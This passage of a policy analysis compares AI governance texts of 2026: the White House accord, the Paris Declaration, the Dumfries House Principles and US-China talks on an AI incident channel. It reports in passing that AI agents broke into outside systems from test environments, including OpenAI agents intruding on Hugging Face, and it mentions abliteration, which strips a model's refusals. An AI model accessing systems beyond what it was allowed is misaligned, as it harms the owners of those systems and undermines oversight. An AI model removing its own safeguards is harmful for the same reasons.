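| Meetings | A yearly summit with technical and ministerial meetings in between | Yearly summits, with the case for technical meetings still to win |

The second track was meant to settle a disagreement about the scope of the summits. The memo argued that a series limited to the dangers of advanced AI could make concentrated progress, and that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. But such a series might look too negative to countries that mainly wanted the benefits of AI. Adding subjects such as misinformation would attract more governments, but it would also bring in many more technology companies and entangle the talks in disputes over social media.

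Critics of the wider summits can cite the Paris summit as evidence. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, recalls that many attendees thought it resembled a trade show promoting AI more than a forum for managing it. The organisers had replaced "AI Safety" in the title with "AI Action". The companies' frameworks were due on the opening day, but the summit did little to examine them.

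The weakness of the narrower meetings was that they left out many governments. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred countries had joined none, according to Chesterman, who worked on the UN's report. Governments that had no say in a rule have less reason to enforce it, as the FATF found with its first blacklist. The UN opened its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

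The guest list probably explains less than either side supposes. The Seoul commitments were promises by companies, and like the gift baskets at the nuclear summits, they needed no other government's consent. Korea and Britain could have announced them at a meeting of a hundred countries. Safety also lost ground in 2025 because a new American administration opposed regulation, and a shorter guest list in Paris would not have changed its position. But the French hosts could have put the Seoul deadline on the agenda. The memo's proposals for a lasting secretariat and joint planning by successive hosts would address this by making somebody responsible for keeping track of what companies had promised the year before.

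The proposal for a core group is harder to carry out. Its suggested criteria, such as national AI capability and jurisdiction over leading developers, would put the United States and China at the centre, but the two governments did not sign the same text in Seoul or Paris. Under the memo's proposal, the leading companies would also join and help set the agenda for reviewing their own conduct. Meanwhile, governments have addressed parts of the subject elsewhere, at the G7 meeting in Evian in June 2026, in separate agreements with developers and in direct talks between Washington and Beijing.

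## The White House, Paris and Dumfries House agreements of 2026 with AI developers

On 17 June 2026, the leaders of the G7 had lunch in Evian, France, with the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a standing forum, which the AI summits had lacked. By early December, governments and companies had produced three new texts: an accord with the White House, a declaration in Paris, and a set of principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. None of them is legally binding or creates a standing body in which several governments meet the developers.

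Only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, took part in all three.

| Companies | White House accord, 29 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November | Launch of the Dumfries House Principles, 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Attended |
| Google, Nvidia | Signed | Did not sign | Attended |
| Meta, xAI | Signed | Did not sign | No report of attendance |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed | Attended |
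| Amazon | Did not sign | Did not sign | Attended |
| Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Synthesia | Did not sign | Signed | No report of attendance |

No Chinese developer signed either the accord or the declaration.

### Four promises at the White House

President Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September. Many reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the President's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

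The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the main clauses. Each company promised internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. It also promised an internal team to check that those controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator to check this independently. An independent board committee would receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixed any problems.

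The design resembles financial auditing, in which internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee all check a company's accounts. But auditors of listed companies follow standards their clients did not write, and investors can read the auditors' opinions. Under the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop the standards themselves, and none of the four promises requires them to publish an auditor's findings. The companies also did not promise to withhold a model whose risks they could not control, as the Seoul signatories had.

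In the one clause that concerns a result, the companies said that their controls would ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Outsiders may learn of a breach without an auditor, because the owner of the affected system may notice the intrusion. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

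Those incidents probably explain the timing of the accord better than the lunch in Evian does. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that several developers had been calling for a slower pace, and that Trump opposed new federal legislation while Congress was deadlocked. The accord let him respond to the incidents without a law.

### Deadlines without known penalties

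The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. The administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, added some dates nine weeks later. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force had adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models.

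On 3 December, administration officials met all six companies, although the White House listed Musk's company as SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the statement issued after the meeting, which set these dates.

| Promise | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | Have "minimum internal standards" for them |
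| Internal team | Form it | |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | |
| Board committee | | "Aim to" have it meet and review compliance |

LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that calls the accord "nonbinding". Semafor's description fits the evidence better. The White House used the phrase "will aim to", which hardly binds a company, for the board committee meant to review whether the company is complying with the rest of the accord.

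The administration announced no enforcement mechanism in September either. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, as Duball points out. The omission matters because the Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. It might have a case against a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor, but a much weaker one against a company that admitted missing the date.

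The dates still make the accord more measurable than it was in September. From 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be newsworthy. The task force's 120 days run until about 12 February, after both deadlines, so it could report on which companies met them, though the companies have not agreed to any public review.

A company could meet every deadline without its models becoming any safer, because meeting the deadlines shows only that an arrangement exists, as with the 12-treaty rule for tax havens. The company chooses its auditor and probably decides how much the auditor may see. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her question is fair, though she has an interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments.

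The accord's effect will also be hard to judge. The companies said in the text that they were committed to the four steps whether or not a law required them, which suggests that some would have taken them anyway. Microsoft and Amazon offer a rough comparison, because they published safety frameworks after Seoul but did not sign the accord. The accord deserves more of the credit if only the six signatories appoint outside auditors. If Microsoft and Amazon do so on the same schedule, the incidents of 2026 or pressure from customers probably had more effect than the accord.

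### What the Paris signatories promised

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. The official text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The signatories mentioned the Evian meeting among the efforts they were building on, but only four G7 members signed. The United States, Germany and Italy did not, and neither did China.

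This leaves the governments with little direct authority over the companies that signed beside them. Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French and Synthesia is British. Black Forest Labs and Domyn come from Germany and Italy, whose governments did not sign. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are subject mainly to American law, as are Google, Meta and xAI, which did not sign either. Google and Meta had promised outside audits at the White House six weeks earlier, so unwillingness to accept audits cannot fully explain why they did not sign in Paris. The Paris text goes further than the accord in one respect, because its signatories accepted the oversight of "competent national authorities". Perhaps that deterred Google and Meta, though OpenAI and Anthropic accepted it.

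The declaration's clauses vary a great deal in how far anyone can check them.

| Commitment | Made by | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Whether each of the nine has opened one |
| Create a public repository and publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format | All signatories | Whether it exists, but not what signatories withheld as sensitive |
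| Establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | All signatories | Whether they publish one |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Companies | Whether a company publishes something, but not whether it is complete |
| Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | Compliance, but only where an authority has set or recognised standards |
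| Support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices" | Companies | Very little, since a company can say that it already does so |
| Build in ways to shut models down, including in training and internal use | Companies | Nothing without access to the company's systems |
| Work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight | Companies | Very little, since working on it is enough |
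| Share information about serious incidents | All signatories | Very little, since they only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring a mechanism |
| Clarify who is liable for large-scale damage | Governments | Nothing, since they only recognise the need |
| Address the removal of models' safeguards | Companies | Nothing, since they only acknowledge the risk |

The clauses at the top of the table are the most promising, but the signatories set no deadlines for them. A government that has not opened a whistleblower channel in 2028 can still say that it intends to open one. The signatories also did not schedule a follow-up meeting or name anyone to review their progress, although they described "tangible and immediate results" as urgent.

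Some of the clauses that are harder to check have more substance. The shutdown promise covers models that a company is still training or using only internally, which matters because the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed happened during testing. The promise is quite precise, since a company either can stop such a model or cannot, but outsiders cannot verify it without access. An independent evaluator with access could test it in an afternoon, so the vague clause on independent evaluation weakens the shutdown clause too.

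The acknowledgement about safeguards was also a bigger concession for some signatories than its wording suggests. It mentions "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Open-weight models are particularly vulnerable because anyone can download and alter them. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs release such models and Hugging Face hosts them, so these companies acknowledged a risk in their own business. In return, the text recognises the benefits of open models. Agreeing on a problem can help bring about later rules, as it did for ozone, but the Paris signatories have not yet said what they would do about this one.

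The promise of a common evaluation framework has the best chance of producing results, because the international network of AI safety institutes, which the declaration mentions, is already able to work on it. The American institute helped found the network, so methods developed by the network might reach American officials even though their government did not sign in Paris.

### Did anyone sign the Dumfries House Principles?

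In September 2026, King Charles invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions among the participants. These discussions produced ten principles, launched on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reports that the guests included the Vatican's ambassador, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web.

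Reports disagree about whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. A more detailed account on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts articles from elsewhere, says the BBC reported that the companies had agreed to the principles but that none had formally signed them. It also says royal sources told the Press Association that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the reception. The launch announcement printed in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) lists no signatories and includes a supportive comment from only one developer, OpenAI. The charity would almost certainly have listed the world's leading AI companies if they had signed, so they most likely endorsed the text without signing it.

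The difference would matter more if the principles required something specific. Most are general, for example that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. According to the announcement, they are meant to frame values and limits, and expressly not to prescribe a regulatory system. They include no reporting requirement, and an outsider could accuse a company of ignoring them but could hardly prove it.

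Two are more demanding. Under one, decisions to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or liberty, must remain human decisions, and a person merely signing off on a machine's choice is not enough. The test is usable, but armies, courts and hospitals would have to apply it, and AI developers cannot promise that on their behalf. The other proposes red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human involvement, and attacks on critical systems. The drafters said such lines should require international agreement, which leaves the hard part, reaching that agreement, to governments.

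The King hoped the relationships formed in the talks would speed up the practical use of the principles, and he described the discussions as including "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Huang had objected in September to a coordinated pause, arguing that each company is responsible for releasing its own technology safely, a position the White House accord also takes. Days later he told the journalist Ezra Klein that if labs could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down".

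Private talks can reveal differences like this, which helps anyone who later has to negotiate rules. They do less to build trust, because a company that intends to race can endorse a principle as easily as any other company.

### Preparing for a law or replacing one

Supporters of these texts mainly cite speed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that technical progress and the lack of consensus had made Congress's earlier report on AI "obsolete". The six companies needed no vote in Congress, and had agreed on dates little more than two months after signing. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would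 ever do.

The accord could also lead to legislation. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This is a weak promise, but six companies that have already appointed auditors and set up board committees would find it awkward to argue that a law requiring these measures was unworkable. California's law on safety frameworks benefited in the same way from steps companies had already taken voluntarily.

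Critics see the missing penalties as a symptom of a larger problem. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told National Public Radio that the only way to reduce the risks was legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers towards unsafe decisions. He believes the public bears the consequences of those decisions. The accord does not address the race, since all six companies could set up the four layers of control and still release models as fast as before. Huang said after the White House meeting that there was "no conflict" between innovation and safety. If Pascal is right about the incentives, companies will be least likely to heed an auditor's warning when a rival is about to release a better model.

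In *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, Gold and Talcott (2026) noted doubts about enforcement before the White House had released the text. A voluntary accord may also delay a law by making one seem unnecessary. Duball calls the accord a stopgap, but Trump, who negotiated it, opposes legislation. The debate in Washington has continued nonetheless. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the task force to set strong security standards for AI agents. In early December, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates published an open letter asking Congress for a separate AI regulator. Democrats will lead the Congress that convenes in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

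Courts may impose consequences sooner. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The plaintiffs rely on a Californian law against unauthorised access to computers, and argue that OpenAI is responsible even though the agents acted on their own. If they win, conduct that breaches both the accord's clause on hacking and the Californian law will carry a financial penalty, imposed under the law rather than the accord. Liability already concerns the management of at least one signatory, Anthropic, which has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to its chatbots.

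### The British plan for 2027

Britain signed the Paris Declaration and wants a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of Parliament at the end of November that AI had reached a "tipping point". According to Freedom Bunker, he wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, which begins in January, to lead work on a global AI agreement that leaders would "ratify" at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. G20 leaders can endorse a text there, but if Burnham means a treaty, each country would have to ratify it afterwards.

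The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because both the United States and China are members. They are also the members hardest to persuade. Neither country signed in Paris, and the American government has preferred an accord with its own companies.

As of early December, the reports gave a place and a month for the agreement but not what governments would promise. The G20 acted quickly on tax havens in 2009 because finance ministers had endorsed a standard five years earlier. The closest equivalent for AI would be the common evaluation framework that the Paris signatories promised without setting a date. If they finish it before the Manchester summit, Burnham will have something specific to propose to the other leaders.

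## The United States and China talks on AI

The United States and China, whose support Burnham's agreement would need, already talk about AI. They have little reason to trust each other on the subject, because each fears that holding back would let the other pull ahead and neither can see what the other's laboratories are doing. Since 2024 they have endorsed one sentence on nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

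### Experts without a mandate

American and Chinese scientists and retired officials began meeting about AI before their governments did, in what diplomats call "track two" talks. Participants can try out an idea and then drop it because none of them speaks for a state.

The best-known series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, and then in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, they asked states to prepare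 jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on how one country could verify another's safety claims.

Think tanks hold quieter talks, including a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and a security centre at Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Former diplomats and retired officers take part, and much of the work concerns military uses of AI and what each side means by the terms it uses.

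The evidence that officials used any of this is mostly that the expert discussions came first. Experts discussed human control of nuclear decisions before the two presidents endorsed it in 2024. The Venice group asked for emergency arrangements two years before the two governments agreed on an incident channel. But the United States had already promised, in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the channel followed a run of alarming events in 2026. The experts probably made these ideas familiar in Beijing and Washington, but it is much harder to show that either government would have acted differently without them.

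### Pugwash and the test ban

Historians have the same difficulty with the Pugwash conferences, the model for most later talks of this kind. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They kept meeting privately as individuals, though the Soviet members needed their government's permission to attend.

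Governments were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests but were stuck on inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments, so Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, and Moscow suspected they would be spies. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations that neither side could tamper with. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections, and the talks stalled again.

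The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. The proposal for the stations, the idea that can most clearly be traced to Pugwash, reached a head of government but was not part of the treaty, because the treaty did not cover underground tests.

Sceptics also attribute the treaty to President Eisenhower's 1959 proposal for a ban limited to the atmosphere, the fright the Cuban missile crisis gave both leaders in October 1962, and public alarm about radioactive fallout in milk. Defenders of Pugwash reply that it taught influential scientists on both sides what instruments could and could not detect, which is a more modest and more believable claim than that it produced the treaty. Jerome Wiesner, for example, attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow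 in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. The defenders' claim also suggests that AI scientists could be most useful in working out how to tell from outside whether a rival is training a dangerous model, which nobody can yet do reliably.

### From Geneva to Washington

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI in November 2023, the same month that both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement.

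The one firm result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the point, which was new for China. It does not cover software that might warn a president of an incoming attack or recommend a response, and a leader with ten minutes to decide may depend heavily on its warnings and advice. Neither side can check the other's compliance.

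Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the second round of talks never reached the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in early 2025. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks only in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing.

One reason for the change was Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had made available to a limited group of users in April. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says that Chinese officials first dismissed the reports as American hype, then began to worry that American firms would build such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics exposed. In her view, this worry gave Beijing a real incentive to discuss misuse and crisis communication, while it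 also hoped to use AI agents to leap ahead.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different explanation for the American side, saying the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists. Fudan University observes that this moved the conversation from military rivalry to a threat that both governments share. It also disputes the size of the lead, citing a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular benchmark in March 2026. If Washington talks because it feels ahead, a narrower gap could make it less willing to talk.

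The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the first AI talks under Trump were due in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that officials had held the talks as part of trade consultations. At the summit that week, the leaders established the dialogue and agreed to set up the incident channel.

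The two sides differed more in tone than in their texts. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### What Shenzhen produced

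In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what he expected from the next meeting. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and would set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. The aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two sides.

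Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and met Xi for about an hour the next day. The two governments have described the results of their three meetings in 2026 as follows.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Bessent: a protocol on best practices, aimed at non-state actors. Trump: they talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" | Foreign ministry: "constructive exchanges" and an agreement to start a government dialogue on AI |
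| Washington, September | White House: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | Foreign ministry: a "China-US AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | State news agency: Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control |

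The September accounts match closely except in what they call the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI".

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting barely overlap. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It attributes the remark about AI to Xi alone and mentions neither the incident channel nor military decisions. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, noted that neither side had announced a major breakthrough. Washington had not published its own account by then.

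Bessent described the agreement on military AI in a CNBC interview on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it from that interview. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a general to order an attack and then leave a swarm of drones to choose its own targets, which the first would forbid.

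The agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the American broadcaster Voice of America (VOA). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither government had explained how the agreement would work. It covers far more than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, but it is a weaker commitment because China has not published it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on what a machine recommends.

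The trade side moved faster. The leaders agreed on a Board of Trade in May, and it first met on 13 November, by video, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But the governments had not said when the tariff cuts it is meant to deliver would start. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls the boards a management device and notes that they leave out the hardest subjects, including AI.

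### What an incident channel needs

If a Chinese hospital network failed and investigators traced the intrusion to an AI agent running on American servers, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government could currently assure the other that such an incident was not an attack.

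A call from Washington would help only if it gave Beijing evidence about whether the intrusion was deliberate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that it was. If Washington would call after 80% of accidents but only 40% of deliberate attacks, in those cases to cover its tracks, then a call lowers the suspicion to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 18%, and silence raises it to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%.

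Now suppose that American companies tell their government about only half of their accidents. Washington can then call after only 40% of accidents. Because it also calls after 40% of attacks, a call leaves the suspicion unchanged at 30%. A channel between the two governments is therefore of little use unless each one hears about accidents at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably appoint technical staff.

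| What the channel needs | What existed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reporting duty at home | Partial. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but to a state office. China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents, which would not cover every failure of an AI system |
| Agreed threshold | None published |
| Named staff | None announced. Senior officials contact one another directly |
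| Protection of secrets | No published rules |

A reporting duty also can't make a company report what it doesn't know. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, the company concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing during that week.

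A threshold for notification is difficult to set because AI incidents have no obvious unit of measurement. The Helsinki signatories could count troops to decide which manoeuvres to announce. Triolo suggests that governments notify each other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that copied records from a Chinese database without damaging anything would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says that both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

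Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Direct contact between senior officials can be quick, but it depends on their answering. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officers who staff a channel every day and test it regularly are easier to reach, because answering is part of their routine rather than a political gesture.

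Protecting sensitive information may be the most difficult requirement. A useful warning would include the kind of model that had escaped control and how it got in, and a rival could learn from both. The White House has accused groups based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, and Bessent speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Triolo thinks a channel could stay useful in tense periods, but its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

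### Less misreading or more time to race

Supporters make modest claims for the talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says dialogue could help both governments understand advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure.

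It is harder for a government to promptly admit that one of its own laboratories has lost control of an AI agent than to attend a meeting, so the other side would learn more from the first honest warning sent through the channel than from several summits.

McGuire also thinks that September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve through talks, because China is near enough to the United States to believe that it can catch up. Each government may then think that racing is in its interest whatever the other does. If so, talks alone will not restrain it. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that summits would not change America's choice to compete with China.

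Some critics suspect that each side is using the talks to gain time. China has an obvious motive. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Beijing needs to stop American export controls from escalating and regards Trump as its best option for doing so. Bessent has said he wants to put American values into AI rules and "roll those out to the world", which would suit a government trying to preserve its lead.

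So far neither government has gained much from the talks. On 15 November, Washington announced a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains. The next day, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Beijing objected to both but still held the meeting. If China hoped the talks would hold off new restrictions, they did not do so in November. Neither government has said its laboratories will slow down. The record gives more support to the complaint that the talks achieve little than to the suspicion that one side is being fooled.

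The talks could also end abruptly. In the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice, but Bessent and He, who lead on AI, also handle the trade dispute. Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. China has broken off safety talks over other disputes before, suspending consultations on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

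## What separates the forums that produced binding or measurable commitments

The US-China talks on AI involve only two governments but have produced little that an outsider can check, while some much larger forums have led to treaties and statutes. The table compares the eight cases. The G20's two 2009 promises have separate rows because their outcomes were so different, and years are counted from the date of the text in the first column.

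| Forum and text | Members | Precision | Follow-up | Outside pressure | Result | Years to result | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | 35 states, including both superpowers | High on manoeuvres, low on human rights | Review meetings every few years | Dissidents, Western trade and credit | Inspections, then an arms treaty | 11, then 15 | Weapons stayed destroyed, but Russia left the treaty in 2023 |
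| Ozone workshops, 1986 | Experts from 23, then 26 countries, some from companies | No promises | Treaty talks already planned | American law and threatened trade bans | Montreal Protocol | 1 | Yes, and governments tightened it |
| FATF standard on terrorist financing, 2001 | G7 and other, mostly rich, states | High on laws, lower on enforcement | Peer review and a public list | Banks' treatment of listed countries | Strong laws in over 100 countries | 14, of which 5 with the present list | Yes, with weak enforcement |
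| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | 53 countries | High for many national pledges, low for communiqués | A summit every two years | Little | Uranium removals, treaty amendment in force | Up to 7 | Removals yes, reporting to leaders no |
| G20 on tax secrecy, 2009 | G20 | High | OECD list and peer review | Threat of sanctions, then American law | Over 300 treaties, then automatic exchange | Under 1, then 8 | Yes, with gaps |
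| G20 on fuel subsidies, 2009 | G20 | Low | Voluntary reviews in pairs | None | No common rule | None after 17 | Nothing to last |
| Seoul AI commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | High for the date, low for the content | None by the hosts | Legislators already at work | 12 published frameworks, similar duties in law | About 1 | Duty to publish yes, several promises to pause no |
| White House, Paris and Dumfries House texts, 2026 | 6 companies; 9 governments and 9 companies; no confirmed signatories | Dates only for the White House accord | None agreed among signatories | AI incidents and a lawsuit | Too early | Too early | Too early |
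| US–China talks on AI, 2024–2026 | 2 governments | Low | Further meetings | AI incidents, trade dispute | Incident channel agreed but not working by mid-November 2026 | Too early | Too early |

High precision here means that an outsider could have spotted a breach from the wording. Several entries are judgements that another reader might change.

### Seven conditions and the cases against them

Seven conditions might explain the differences between the forums. A condition fails if the table shows a forum that got a result without it, or one that had it and got no result.

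Having few parties seems to help. Few companies made CFCs, and two blocs of governments had blocked the ozone protocol, so a settlement needed only a few parties to change position. Small numbers also make bargaining easier and breaches easier to trace. But the American and Chinese talks have only two parties, and that alone gives neither side a reason to concede.

Officials in the ozone talks also agreed on the problem, since by 1985 they were debating how to control CFCs and no longer whether to. The G20's fuel-subsidy promise counts against this condition, because the leaders agreed that the subsidies encouraged waste but set no date for ending them.

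The two G20 promises are the best evidence that checkable wording matters, because the same governments made both within six months. The ozone workshops are the best evidence against this, since their participants promised nothing and governments had a treaty a year later. A checkable promise can also use the wrong measure. Tax havens, for example, signed many of their twelve treaties with one another.

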